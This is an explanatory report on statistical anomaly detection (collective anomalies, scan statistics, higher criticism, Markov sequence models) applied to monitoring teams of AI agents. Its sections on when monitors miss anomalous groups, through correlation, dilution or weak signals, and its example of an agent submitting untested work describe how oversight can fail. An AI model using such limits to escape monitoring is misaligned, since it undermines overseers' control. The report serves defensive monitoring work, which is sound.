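# Anomaly detection in groups, networks and multi-component systems, and its use for monitoring interacting AI agents

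## What anomaly detection is and what the Chandola survey covers

Anomaly detection means finding data that do not fit a model of normal behaviour. Banks use it to find stolen cards, engineers to find failing turbines, and network administrators to find break-ins. Statisticians were already studying outliers in the 19th century, and "outlier" is still a common synonym for "anomaly". In the simplest cases a single record stands out, such as one enormous payment. In harder cases every record looks ordinary and only the combination is odd, as when a series of routine computer events together make up a data theft. The harder cases are typical of systems with many interacting parts, such as groups of people, computer networks, aircraft and, more recently, teams of AI agents.

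Most writing on anomaly detection refers back to *Anomaly Detection* (2009), a survey by Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, three computer scientists at the University of Minnesota. The survey brings together techniques from statistics, machine learning, data mining and several other fields, and groups them by their assumptions about normal and anomalous data. It has 10,531 citations in the Scopus database, according to the University at Buffalo's page for the article.

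### Anomalies, noise and novelty

Chandola and colleagues define anomalies as patterns that do not conform to "a well defined notion of normal behavior". They illustrate this with a scatter plot that has two dense clouds of points, which are the normal regions, and a few points far from both. A point is anomalous only relative to a baseline, meaning the model or sample of normal behaviour that an analyst compares new data against, so changing the baseline can make the same point normal.

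*Anomaly Detection: A Survey* distinguishes anomalies from noise by whether they interest the analyst. Noise also departs from the expected pattern, but it is of no interest and hinders analysis, so analysts either remove it or choose a method that tolerates it. Novelty detection looks for patterns that have not appeared before, such as a new topic in a newsgroup. It differs from anomaly detection in that analysts usually add a novel pattern to the model of normal behaviour once they have found it.

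These distinctions concern purpose more than method. According to *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020), people use essentially the same techniques to find points in regions of low probability, whether they call those points "anomalies", "outliers" or "novelties". A detector alone therefore cannot determine whether an unusual pattern is a fault, an error in the data or the start of a lasting change in what is normal.

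The hard part of anomaly detection is defining the boundary of normal behaviour. No one can list every normal behaviour in advance, and a case near the boundary may fall on the wrong side of it. Attackers adapt their actions to look normal. Normal behaviour also changes over time, which is called drift, so last year's baseline may not fit this year's data. The meaning of a deviation also depends on the field. A small change in body temperature may be a warning sign, while a change of similar size in a share price is normal. Chandola and colleagues conclude that the general problem is not easy to solve and that most techniques solve one specific version of it.

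### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

A point anomaly is a single data instance that is unusual compared with the rest of the data. For example, if the data are one cardholder's transactions and the only feature is the amount spent, a payment far above that person's usual range is a point anomaly. This is the simplest type of anomaly, and most research has dealt with it.

A contextual anomaly is an instance that is unusual in its context but would be normal in another. For example, a temperature of 35°F may be normal in winter at a given place but would be anomalous there in summer. In another example from the Chandola survey, a shopper spends about $100 a week except in Christmas week, when the bill reaches $1,000, so a $1,000 week in July is a contextual anomaly. To find such anomalies, an analyst has to separate the attributes that define the context (the date, the place, the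 user) from those that describe the behaviour (the temperature, the amount spent). Contextual methods are difficult to apply when this split is not obvious.

A collective anomaly is a set of related instances that is unusual as a set, though each member may be normal. The survey's medical example is an electrocardiogram that stays at a low value for an abnormally long time, which is the sign of a premature heartbeat. The same low value occurs throughout a healthy trace, so only its duration is abnormal. The other example is a computer's event log in which a buffer overflow (a way of making a program run an intruder's code), a remote login over ssh and a file transfer over ftp appear among web requests, e-mail, and other logins and transfers. Together, these three events match a typical attack in which an intruder breaks in through the web and copies data to another machine. According to the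 survey, the individual events are not anomalies when they occur elsewhere in the log. The example is somewhat stylised, since many security teams would want to know about a buffer overflow on its own, but remote logins and file transfers are everyday events.

Point anomalies can occur in any data set. Contextual anomalies require attributes that define a context. Collective anomalies can occur only where the instances are related, such as by order in time, position in space or a link in a network. The categories overlap, because a point or collective anomaly becomes a contextual one when an analyst examines it within a context. A set can be anomalous when no member is, partly because many slight deviations can add up to strong evidence.

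Researchers still use this classification, though not always carefully. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) attributes the three types to the survey, but describes a collective anomaly as a related set of anomalous instances. This excludes sets whose members are all normal individually, and that possibility is what makes collective anomalies difficult. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026) adds "logical" anomalies to the original three types and distinguishes low-level sensory anomalies from high-level semantic ones. A semantic anomaly can be very close to normal instances in the raw data and differ from them only in meaning.

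### Labels, scores and measures of success

A label marks a data instance as normal or anomalous. Labels are expensive because a human expert usually has to assign them, and labels for anomalies are harder to get than labels for normal behaviour. In air traffic safety, for example, an anomaly may be a catastrophe, and catastrophes are rare. Chandola and colleagues distinguish three settings by which labels are available.

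- In supervised detection the training data contain labelled examples of both normal and anomalous behaviour. The task is then ordinary classification, with the complication that anomalies are scarce and may not represent the anomalies still to come. The survey leaves supervised methods aside.
- In semisupervised detection the training data contain only examples known to be normal. The detector learns a model of them and flags whatever fits badly. Spacecraft engineers work this way, because they have plenty of data from healthy components and cannot easily model an accident.
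- Unsupervised detection uses no labels at all. It assumes instead that normal instances are far more frequent than anomalies in the data under examination, and it raises many false alarms when that assumption fails.

Other authors use the same terms differently. *From Unsupervised to Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection Methods for HRRP Targets* (2021), a study of radar data, calls training on normal samples alone "unsupervised" and uses "semi-supervised" for training that also includes a few labelled anomalies. Readers comparing results across papers therefore have to check what data each detector was trained on. The rest of this report follows the survey's usage.

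Some detectors only label an instance or a set as normal or anomalous. Others give it an anomaly score, which measures how far it departs from the baseline. An analyst can then examine the highest-scoring cases or choose a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but also produces more false alarms.

Several measures describe a detector's performance. Suppose a log contains 10,000 sessions, of which 100 are anomalies, and a detector raises an alarm on 80 of the anomalies and 198 of the 9,900 normal sessions.

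- The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm: 198 / 9,900, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real: 80 / (80 + 198), or about 29%.
- Recall is the share of real anomalies that the detector finds: 80 / 100, or 80%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is about 0.42. The harmonic mean stays low if either of its two components is low.

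The example has low precision despite a false positive rate of only 2%, because normal sessions outnumber anomalies 99 to one. The false alarms are therefore more than twice as numerous as the anomalies caught. Chandola and colleagues note that in intrusion detection, where the data run to millions of records, false alarms on a few percent of them can overwhelm an analyst.

All four measures depend on the threshold, but AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that the detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every anomaly scores above every normal case. A high AUC does not guarantee a useful detector, because it covers all thresholds, including those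 that produce too many false alarms to be usable.

### Six families of technique

The survey's main contribution is to state the assumption behind each family of techniques, so that users can check whether that assumption holds for their data.

- Classification techniques assume that a classifier can learn to tell normal from anomalous instances using the features available. A one-class classifier, trained only on normal data, draws a boundary around them and flags anything outside it.
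- Nearest-neighbour techniques assume that normal instances lie in dense neighbourhoods and anomalies lie far from their closest neighbours. A basic anomaly score is the distance from an instance to its kth nearest neighbour, for some chosen number k.
- Clustering techniques assume that normal instances form clusters. The assumption comes in three variants: anomalies belong to no cluster, or they lie far from the centre of the nearest one, or they belong to clusters that are small or sparse. The last variant exists because anomalies sometimes form clusters of their own, which the distance to a centre would miss.
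- Statistical techniques assume that normal instances fall in the high-probability regions of a stochastic model and anomalies in the low-probability regions. For data with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, a common rule flags everything more than three standard deviations from the mean, a range that contains 99.7% of the data.
- Information-theoretic techniques assume that anomalies make the information content of a data set irregular. If C(D) is the complexity of the data set D, measured for instance by the size of the compressed file, the method looks for the smallest subset I whose removal lowers the complexity most, that is, for which C(D) − C(D − I) is largest.
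- Spectral techniques assume that some projection of the data into fewer dimensions makes normal and anomalous instances look clearly different. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions in which the data vary most and least. An instance that breaks the usual correlations between attributes has a large value along a direction in which normal instances hardly vary.

An example in the Chandola survey shows how a method's assumptions can determine which anomalies it finds. The normal data form many tight clusters arranged in a ring, and a few anomalies lie in the empty middle. A one-class classifier may draw a single circle around the whole ring and accept the anomalies inside it as normal, while nearest-neighbour and clustering methods find them easily. If the anomalies are numerous and form a tight cluster, the nearest-neighbour and clustering methods fail as well, because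 the anomalies have close neighbours and a cluster of their own.

Basic histogram methods, which belong to the statistical family, count how often each value of each attribute occurs in normal data and add up the results attribute by attribute. They therefore miss an instance whose values are each very common but whose combination of values is very rare. The spectral example above does better because it models the correlations between attributes. A method can detect an unusual combination only if its baseline describes how the attributes occur together.

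The tools have changed considerably since 2009. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* describes a shift to foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data. These models can detect anomalies with few or no examples of a task, and they often do better than models built for the purpose. Pretraining reduces the need for task-specific data, but presumably not the need to decide what is normal for a particular system. The survey's question about assumptions applies to the new detectors too.

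### What the 2009 article leaves out

The survey defines collective anomalies but does not systematically cover the methods for finding them, which people who cite the definition often miss. Chandola and colleagues explain that these methods differ greatly from those for point and contextual anomalies and need a separate discussion. They devote a section to contextual methods and refer readers elsewhere for collective ones. Some examples involving system calls and changing graphs do appear in the sections on applications and on the six families of techniques.

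That treatment is in the longer technical report of the same title, Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar's *Anomaly Detection* (2007). Its section 11 sorts collective methods by the relation between the data instances:

- Sequential methods look for unusual sequences or subsequences, in system-call logs or time series for example.
- Spatial methods look for unusual connected regions, mainly in images.
- Graph methods look for unusual connected subgraphs in a network of nodes and edges.

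Sequences take up most of the section, because several important fields produce sequential data and researchers had studied sequences extensively. Spatial and graph methods together get less than a page, and the discussion of graphs sits under the heading for spatial anomalies, where readers could easily miss it. *Anomaly Detection for Discrete Sequences* (2009) is a separate survey of sequences by the same authors, who did not write a similar survey of graphs at that time.

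The gap is awkward because, according to the survey, the interesting anomalies in most fields of application are complex, meaning contextual or collective, while most research on algorithms had concentrated on simple ones. The closing pages of the 2009 article spend three sentences on complex systems, which they name as an upcoming area for anomaly detection. They give an aircraft with many components as an example and add that detection in such systems involves modelling the interaction among the components. The one work cited there used Bayesian networks, which represent how variables depend on one another, to monitor internet services. The closing pages also briefly mention "bulk" anomalies, which are so common that they outnumber normal data.

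### Language-model agents and systems of agents

Multi-component systems made of language-model agents did not exist when the survey appeared. A language-model agent is a program built on a large language model. It repeatedly plans a step towards a goal, acts through tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and observes the result. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes a multi-agent system as two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows. The link between two agents may be a message, a structured request from one program to another, or a file that both can read and edit.

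Monitoring the whole system as well as each agent is useful because some failures arise from interactions between agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". They describe six failure modes, including conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors until they reach a false consensus, and monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models all fail on the same input. In a single agent's log, the first might look like reasonable agreement with other agents, and the second like an isolated mistake. Individual agents still need monitoring, since many failures of the whole system begin with one agent's error that then spreads.

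Both studies identify ways such systems can fail, but neither measures how often they do. Reid and colleagues concluded from conversations with companies in mid-2026 that organisations seldom deliberately connected agents to one another, except in coding tools where one agent hands parts of a task to several others working in parallel. Few organisations can therefore have had a long record of normal multi-agent behaviour to use as a baseline.

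## When a collection is anomalous though its members are not

A monitor that scores each agent separately can miss an anomalous group whose members all look ordinary. Scoring the group as a whole can detect it if someone already knows which agents belong together. Otherwise, there are so many possible groups that some will look suspicious by chance.

### Separating collective anomalies from similar cases

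Chandola and colleagues' definition of a collective anomaly allows the members to be normal but does not require it, so a run of enormous card payments would also qualify. A stricter condition excludes such cases by requiring the collection to remain anomalous after the analyst removes every member that would raise an alarm on its own.

*A Formal Approach to Anomaly Detection* (Eriksson and Kjellström, 2016) makes the definitions more exact by splitting every detection method into four choices: the candidates to score, the data to compare each candidate with, a measure of how different the two are, and a way to turn the results into scores or labels. The types of anomaly differ only in the candidates and the comparison data. This gives four types, because a collection can also be anomalous relative to a context.

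| Type | What the detector scores | What it compares the candidate with |
|---|---|---|
| Point anomaly | One instance | The rest of the data |
| Contextual anomaly | One instance | A context, such as the same user's history |
| Collective anomaly | A set of instances | The rest of the data |
| Collective contextual anomaly | A set of instances | A context |

A cluster of point anomalies doesn't need its own row, because a detector that scores instances one at a time will find every member.

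### Six card payments of $75

Chalapathy and Chawla (2019), in *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection*, illustrate the difference with a list of card transactions. They mark a payment of $1,127.80 at the Monaco Café as a point anomaly, and six payments of exactly $75.00 at a shop called Mobil Mart as a collective anomaly. The other payments range from $28 to $128, so a single $75 payment would probably attract no attention.

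The same fraud can be a collective anomaly in the bank's raw records and a point anomaly in a table of summaries. Suppose the bank adds a column that counts recent purchases at the same shop. The later $75 payments then have an extreme value in that column, so an ordinary point detector can find them. Chandola and colleagues list a high rate of purchase among the signs of card fraud that appear as point anomalies. The column makes detection easier, but someone has to think of it in advance.

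Whether a collection is anomalous also depends on what it is compared with. Six $75 fuel payments may look odd beside payments on the bank's other cards but be normal for someone who regularly buys that much fuel for work. The same pattern may be common across the bank but very strange for a cardholder who has no car. The six payments are then a collective contextual anomaly, because they are anomalous only in the context of that cardholder.

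Six payments of $1,127.80 at the Monaco Café would be a cluster of point anomalies, and the bank could stop each one without looking at the others. Grouping them might help an investigator see that they belong to one incident, but it isn't needed to detect them.

### Foorthuis's objection to the three types

*On the Nature and Types of Anomalies* (Foorthuis, 2020) rejects the division into point, contextual and collective anomalies because the types can overlap, as when a collective anomaly is also contextual. Foorthuis also considers the types too abstract, and objects that whether something counts as a contextual anomaly depends on the context the analyst selects. His own typology uses only properties of the data and has three broad groups, nine basic types and 63 subtypes.

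The three groups are:

- Atomic univariate anomalies are single cases with an unusual value, such as a person 246 cm tall.
- Atomic multivariate anomalies are single cases whose values are unusual only in combination, such as a ten-year-old who is 180 cm tall. A temperature that is too high for the season also belongs here.
- Aggregate anomalies are groups of related cases that deviate as a collective.

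The $75 payments are aggregate anomalies in this scheme. They resemble one of Foorthuis's examples, a login event that normally occurs now and then but suddenly occurs many times in a row, which may be a hacking attempt. He would settle the question of the extra column with two rules. The analyst classifies the data set being examined, so a newly derived table counts as a new starting point, and then picks the simplest type that captures the deviation.

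Foorthuis divides aggregate anomalies into "point-based" ones, which are small clusters of individually deviant points, and "distribution-based" ones, which deviate only in group-level characteristics such as their mean or variance. Classifying the point-based kind as aggregates is disputed. He does so because the literature does, but accepts that treating the points as single anomalies may sometimes be more appropriate.

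His objection is fair if the aim is to file every anomaly under exactly one heading. It matters less for choosing a detector, because what to score and what to compare it with are separate decisions, and the four-way table covers every combination. Leaving out contexts chosen by the analyst also makes some anomalies harder to detect. A bank can hardly detect fraud without comparing payments with the cardholder's own habits, and a monitor of AI agents will usually need information about each agent's task.

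### A worked example with 1,000 agents

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents in 20 teams of 50, and a detector gives each agent a daily anomaly score. Normal agents' scores are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One team then starts doing something slightly wrong, which raises each member's score by one standard deviation.

Raising an alarm for every individual score above 3 is nearly useless here. A normal agent exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135, so the 950 normal agents produce about 1.3 false alarms a day. A shifted agent exceeds 3 with probability 0.023, so the 50 shifted agents produce about 1.1 true alarms. The company would hardly notice the difference between these 2.4 alarms and the 1.35 it would get on average on a day when nothing was wrong.

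The team's average is far more informative. The mean of 50 independent scores has a standard error of 1/√50, or about 0.14. A shift of 1 therefore puts the team's mean 7.07 standard errors above normal, which would almost never happen by chance.

However, the company has to check all 20 teams, and each check can raise a false alarm. If each check has a false positive rate of 5%, at least one team will raise a false alarm on 64% of normal days. This is the multiple testing problem. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Here it allows 0.25% per team, which raises the threshold from 1.64 to about 2.81 standard errors, and the shifted team is still far above that.

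Now suppose the 50 shifted agents are scattered across the company and nobody knows which they are. There are about 10^85 ways to choose 50 agents out of 1,000, and the set with the highest average is the 50 top scorers. Even when no agents are shifted, the top 50 average about 2.06, or 14.6 standard errors, whereas the shifted agents average only 1. When 50 agents are shifted, the average of the top 50 rises to about 2.19, and only about 11 of those 50 are shifted agents.

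| Candidate sets of 50 agents | Alarm threshold, in standard errors | Result for the shifted group, at 7.07 |
|---|---|---|
| One known team | 1.64 | Detected |
| 20 known teams | 2.81 | Detected |
| One million listed sets | 5.33 | Detected about 96% of the time |
| All possible sets (about 10^85) | Above 14.6 | Missed |

The analyst can test a long list of candidate groups, but not an unlimited one. The list has to be restricted to groups whose members are related in some way, such as belonging to the same team, editing the same file or exchanging messages. The analyst has to choose that relation before looking at the scores, because almost any 50 high scorers will have something in common, and choosing the relation afterwards would amount to an unrestricted search.

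Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues (2010), in *On Combinatorial Testing Problems*, analyse a simple "averaging test" that can be used without knowing which agents belong to the anomalous group. It adds up all the scores and raises an alarm if the total is more than half the expected shift. In the example, the total rises by 50 and its standard deviation is √1,000, or about 31.6, so the shift is 1.58 standard deviations. The test would raise a false alarm on 21% of normal days and miss the problem on 21% of days when there is one. An alarm is therefore weak evidence that something is wrong, and it doesn't identify the agents responsible.

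All these calculations concern a change in the average. A team's scores can also have a normal average but an unusual spread or mixture, and detecting this requires methods that compare whole distributions.

### What happens when members are correlated

The assumption of independence is doubtful for AI agents. Agents built on the same model may respond in the same way to the same confusing input, and agents on the same team also share instructions, files and messages. Their scores can rise and fall together even when nothing is wrong, so 50 of these scores contain less information than 50 independent ones.

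If every pair of members has correlation ρ, the standard error of the mean of m scores with standard deviation 1 is

√((1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m).

With m = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the standard error is 0.34 instead of 0.14. A shift of one standard deviation is then 2.9 standard errors, barely above the threshold for 20 teams, and the test would miss it almost half the time. A larger team would hardly help, because the shift could never exceed 1/√0.1, or about 3.2 standard errors, however many members the team had.

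Ignoring the correlation is even worse. If an analyst keeps using the standard error for independent scores, the threshold will be far too low, and each normal team will raise a false alarm 12% of the time instead of 0.25%. If the teams are independent of one another, at least one of the 20 will raise a false alarm on about 93% of normal days.

How much correlation weakens the test depends on which agents share its cause. Suppose all 1,000 agents run on one model, and changes in its inputs move every score by the same amount. The analyst can cancel this common movement by subtracting the average of the other 950 agents from the team's average. With the same correlation of 0.1, the shift is again about 7.3 standard errors. The subtraction does not help if only the team's members share the cause, for instance because they use a different model from the other agents. It also hides any fault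 that affects all the agents equally, such as the failure on a common input that Reid and colleagues call monoculture collapse.

### Scan statistics

The check of the 20 teams is a small case of a scan statistic, which is the largest standardised total over a list of candidate clusters. Arias-Castro, Candès and Durand (2011), in *Detection of an Anomalous Cluster in a Network*, write it as

max over K of (1/√|K|) × Σ X_v,

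where K is a candidate cluster with |K| members, X_v is the score of node v, and the sum runs over the nodes in K. The normal hypothesis is that every score has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The alternative is that the members of one cluster on the list have a higher mean. Dividing by √|K| gives every cluster's total the same standard deviation under the normal hypothesis, so that clusters of different sizes are comparable.

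Scan statistics are the most common method for detecting disease outbreaks, and many of the versions used for this come from the work of the statistician Martin Kulldorff. The nodes are places, and the data are often counts of cases. A typical candidate is a cylinder, meaning a circle on the map followed over a period of time. The search is limited by nearness on the map, since an outbreak is likely to affect places close to one another.

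Agents don't have positions on a map, but a company could scan over teams, projects, or groups close together in the communication graph. Looking for anomalies that are still going on would help, because weaker signals can then be detected. Arias-Castro and colleagues show this for a single node observed over T time points. If the change may have begun and ended at any time, the total signal has to reach about √(2 ln T) standard errors. If the change is still present at the last time point, a signal of order √(ln ln T) is enough, because only its start time is unknown.

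Even a limited list of candidates may take too much computation to check in full. Arias-Castro and colleagues scan a smaller set of representative clusters, chosen so that every candidate overlaps heavily with at least one. In large networks, this loses very little detection power. Some shapes remain difficult to search for. For example, finding the highest-scoring path through a network is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves all large cases in a practical time.

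Their analysis assumes independent scores and a central processor that has all the data. For dependent scores, they cite a solution by Hall and Jin that applies when the nodes lie along a line and their correlation fades with distance. They expected the result to extend to higher dimensions but had not proved it. Agents that share a model are a different case because their correlation need not fade with distance.

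### Higher criticism

Higher criticism tests whether a small, unknown fraction of many scores is anomalous. *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) takes the name and the basic idea from the statistician John Tukey. In class notes from 1976, Tukey told of a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would have produced 12.5 on average.

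Tukey proposed comparing the observed fraction of significant results with the expected one. For n tests at level α, the statistic is

√n × (fraction significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

He suggested that a value of 2 or more at the 5% level indicates that the results as a whole are significant. The psychologist's value is −0.44, and it would have taken 20 significant tests to reach 2. Donoho and Jin extend the idea by calculating the statistic at every level up to some limit and taking the maximum, so the analyst does not have to guess where the excess will be largest. For a small shift, the most informative scores are about twice as high as the shift, because normal scores are so much rarer there.

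Higher criticism requires no list of candidate groups. One use Donoho and Jin propose is the early detection of a biological attack, when a few unknown places in a region show slightly raised rates of a symptom and none is yet alarming by itself. However, the method tests only whether some scores are anomalous and does not identify which ones. Identifying the anomalous scores requires stronger signals than detecting that some exist.

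To find the limits of the method, Donoho and Jin let the anomalous fraction be n^(−β), with β between 1/2 and 1, and the shift be √(2r ln n). The smallest detectable r is then

- β − 1/2, if β is at most 3/4;
- (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is larger.

Above this boundary, the sum of the false positive rate and the miss rate approaches 0 as n grows. Below it, the sum approaches 1 for every test, which is no better than guessing. Higher criticism works everywhere above the boundary without knowing the fraction or the shift. A test that uses only the highest score also works everywhere above the boundary when anomalies are very rare (β of 3/4 or more), but it needs a larger shift when they are more common.

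For 10 anomalous agents among 1,000, β is 2/3 and the boundary is a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations. This figure is only a rough guide, because the formula describes the limit of very large n. The earlier example of 50 anomalous agents in 1,000 has a β of about 0.43, which is outside the formula's range. With that proportion of anomalous agents, summing all the scores would be enough in the limit, but 1,000 agents are too few for it to work well. Higher criticism does no better. The expected value of Tukey's statistic peaks at about 1.5 in this example, below his cut-off of 2.

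Correlation is a serious problem here too, because Donoho and Jin assume independent tests. Suppose a factor common to all 1,000 agents gives their scores a correlation of 0.1. When that factor is one standard deviation above its mean, the expected number of scores above the 5% level rises from 50 to about 81. Tukey's statistic then exceeds 4, although no agent is anomalous.

### When no method can succeed

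Some anomalous groups cannot be detected reliably even when the analyst knows which group to check. For a single known cluster K whose members' scores all shift by μ, the total signal is Λ = μ√|K|. Arias-Castro and colleagues give 2 × P(Z > Λ/2), where Z is a standard Gaussian variable, as the smallest sum of the false positive rate and the miss rate that any test of these scores can achieve. For the team of 50, this minimum is about 0.0004 when the shift is 1 and 0.72 when the shift is 0.1.

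A shift must be larger to be detectable when the analyst does not know which team has shifted. A bound from Addario-Berry and colleagues applies directly to the 20 teams of 50. If one unknown team has shifted by less than about 0.25 standard deviations, every test has a combined error of at least one half.

When the candidates are not fixed teams, the limit depends on the shape of the clusters. Arias-Castro and colleagues find the following limits for large networks of m nodes:

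- For compact clusters on a map, detection becomes possible when Λ exceeds about √(2 ln(m/|K|)). With 50 nodes out of 1,000 this is 2.4, or a shift of 0.35 standard deviations per node. The exact shape of the cluster hardly matters, because most of the difficulty comes from not knowing its location.
- For very small connected clusters in a grid, the limit is about √(2 ln m), or 3.7 for 1,000 nodes. Each member of a cluster of four would have to shift by almost two standard deviations.
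- For long, thin paths in a grid, the necessary Λ grows roughly with the square root of the path's length. The shift per node then does not fall as the path gets longer, because the number of possible paths grows so quickly.

These results are for maps and grids, and a communication graph may not resemble either. If every agent can message every other, any set of agents is connected, so requiring clusters to be connected doesn't rule out any of them. For the requirement to be useful, the relation that defines the graph has to link only some pairs of agents.

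*On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (Choi, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) compares known groups with arbitrary ones. When the possible groups are a known list of non-overlapping sets of size K among n scores, the smallest detectable shift is of order 1/√K. When the group can be any set of size K, it is of order √n/K, as long as that is below 1. With K = 50 and n = 1,000, the two values are 0.14 and 0.63, so knowing the teams lowers the smallest detectable shift by a factor of about 4.5. These orders leave out constants and slowly growing factors, so neither value can be used as a threshold. For example, the averaging test performed poorly at a shift of 1, which is above both.

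Suppose instead that the anomaly lies in the links between agents. Every pair within an unknown group of 50 exchanges enough extra messages to raise its standardised traffic by one standard deviation. The group has 1,225 pairs, so its total rises by 1,225. In pure noise, the highest total for any 50 of the 1,000 agents averages at most about 690, by a general bound in Addario-Berry and colleagues. An exhaustive search would therefore detect the group without a prior list of members, but it would have to check about 10^85 candidate groups.

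Faster methods exist for stronger signals. For groups of 50 among 1,000 agents, Choi and colleagues' formulas give a smallest statistically detectable shift of order 0.14 per link, rising to order 0.4 for algorithms that run in a practical time. A shift between the two would be detectable in principle but apparently not in practice. The higher limit rests on a conjecture about which problems are hard to compute. The general form of that conjecture has known counterexamples, so Choi and colleagues treat it as evidence rather than proof.

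## Unusual sequences of events, from system calls to agent logs

Because the events in a log are ordered, a search for anomalous groups can be limited to runs of consecutive events, much as a list of known teams limits it. A log of 1,000 events contains only 951 runs of 50 consecutive events, compared with about 10^85 arbitrary sets of 50. The order also carries information. An agent that edits a file, submits it and then tests it performs the same actions as one that tests before submitting, but it submits untested work.

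### Three versions of the problem

Chandola and colleagues' survey of discrete sequences (ordered lists of events from a finite set of symbols) gives an example from a computer's command log. On four normal days, a user logs in, enters a password, reads mail, browses the web and logs out. The fifth log only repeats "login" and "password", which suggests that someone is guessing passwords, although each command is normal on its own.

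The survey distinguishes three problems, all of which can arise on the same computer:

- **An unusual sequence among many.** A security analyst has records of past sessions and wants to know whether a new session differs from them. Most research deals with this problem.
- **An unusual stretch within a long sequence.** The analyst has several months of one user's activity and wants to know whether someone else used the account at some point.
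- **A pattern that occurs unusually often or rarely.** One failed login followed by a successful one is normal now and then, but suspicious if it happens many times in a day.

The basic method for the second problem cuts the long sequence into overlapping windows of a fixed length. A window's anomaly score can be its distance to the most similar window that doesn't overlap it. Overlapping windows are excluded because they share most of their events. An intrusion that happened twice in the same way could still go undetected, since each occurrence would closely match the other. Using the distance to the third most similar window, for example, reduces this risk.

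For the third problem, the basic score is the absolute difference between a pattern's frequency in the new sequence and its average frequency in normal sequences. If a pattern normally occurs twice per 100 commands but occurs 15 times per 100 in the new sequence, the score is 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.13. The method can also find a pattern that has become too rare, for example because an agent has stopped running tests. A separate statistical test is needed to decide whether a difference of 0.13 is more than chance.

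### Kernel, window and Markov techniques

Three main types of technique address the first problem. Kernel techniques score the whole sequence at once, window techniques score short stretches of it, and Markov techniques score each event given the events just before it.

A kernel technique needs a measure of similarity between two sequences. It calculates the similarity of the new sequence to each normal one, and then applies an ordinary point detector, such as the distance to the kth nearest neighbour. A common measure is the length of the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of events that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing by the lengths of the two sequences makes the results comparable:

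similarity(A, B) = |LCS(A, B)| / √(|A| × |B|).

Suppose the only normal run on record is plan, edit, test, submit. A run that skips the test shares three events with it, so the similarity is 3/√12, or 0.87. In another run, the first test fails, and the agent edits and tests again before submitting. Its similarity is 4/√24, or 0.82, so the agent that retested looks more unusual than the one that skipped the test. A larger collection of normal runs would probably include some with repeated tests and correct this. But a larger collection would not help much with long logs, where one missing event hardly changes the similarity (a log of 40 events with one test removed is still 0.99 similar to the original).

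Window techniques deal better with short anomalies. The basic one, called t-STIDE, has four steps:

1. Slide a window of k events along every normal sequence, one event at a time, and count how often each distinct window occurs.
2. Slide a window of the same length along the new sequence and look up each window's count.
3. Mark a window as anomalous if its count is below a threshold.
4. Use the share of anomalous windows as the sequence's anomaly score.

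A very small k makes almost every window common, even during an attack, and a very large k makes almost every window rare, even in normal use. A brief attack may also barely raise the share of anomalous windows over a whole sequence. The "leaky bucket" method avoids this problem by keeping a running total that rises by 1 for each anomalous window and falls by 1 for each normal one, but never below zero. Several anomalous windows close together then push the total over the alarm threshold, while the same number spread through the log may not.

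A Markov technique assumes that the next event depends only on the last k events. It estimates each probability from the normal data as

P(event | last k events) = (count of those k events followed by this event) / (count of those k events).

Multiplying the probabilities of successive events gives the probability of the sequence, and a low probability means a high anomaly score. Estimates for rare histories are unreliable. For example, if a particular history of five events occurred only once in the normal data, the event that followed it gets an estimated probability of 1. Variable Markov techniques therefore use a shorter history when the full one is too rare, and sparse techniques ignore some of the earlier events. Both reduce false alarms but can also make an anomalous event look normal.

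Window and Markov techniques can raise an alarm while the sequence is still running. Kernel techniques compare whole sequences, so they are poorly suited to stopping an agent before it finishes.

### A Markov model of an agent's log

Consider a coding agent whose every run begins with a plan. In its normal logs, the next event depends on the current one with these probabilities:

| From | To | Probability |
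|---|---|---|
| Plan | Edit | 0.9 |
| Edit | Test | 0.8 |
| Test | Submit | 0.5 |
| Edit | Submit | 0.02 |

The remaining probability goes to other steps, such as another edit after a failed test. The run "plan, edit, test, submit" has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The run "plan, edit, submit" has probability 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, 20 times lower. Planning, editing and submitting are all common events, so a detector that scored each event separately would miss the unusual step from edit to submit.

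These raw probabilities cannot be used as anomaly scores, because they shrink as a run gets longer. A normal run of 20 steps, each with a probability of 0.8, has a total probability of 0.8^20, or 0.0115. A threshold low enough to accept this run would also accept the run that skipped testing.

One solution is to average the logarithms of the step probabilities, which is the same as taking their geometric mean. The 20-step run then scores 0.8, the short normal run 0.71 and the run without a test 0.13. Chandola and colleagues report that averaging logarithms worked better on protein sequences than comparing each event's probability with its overall frequency.

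However, averaging reintroduces dilution. If one of the 20 steps is a jump from edit to submit, with probability 0.02, and the other 19 have probability 0.8, the mean is 0.67, only slightly below that of the short normal run. With one such jump in 100 steps, the mean is 0.77, which is above that of the short normal run. The lowest step probability would be a better score here, because it is 0.02 at any length. But long runs have more chances to contain a rare step, which is the multiple testing problem again.

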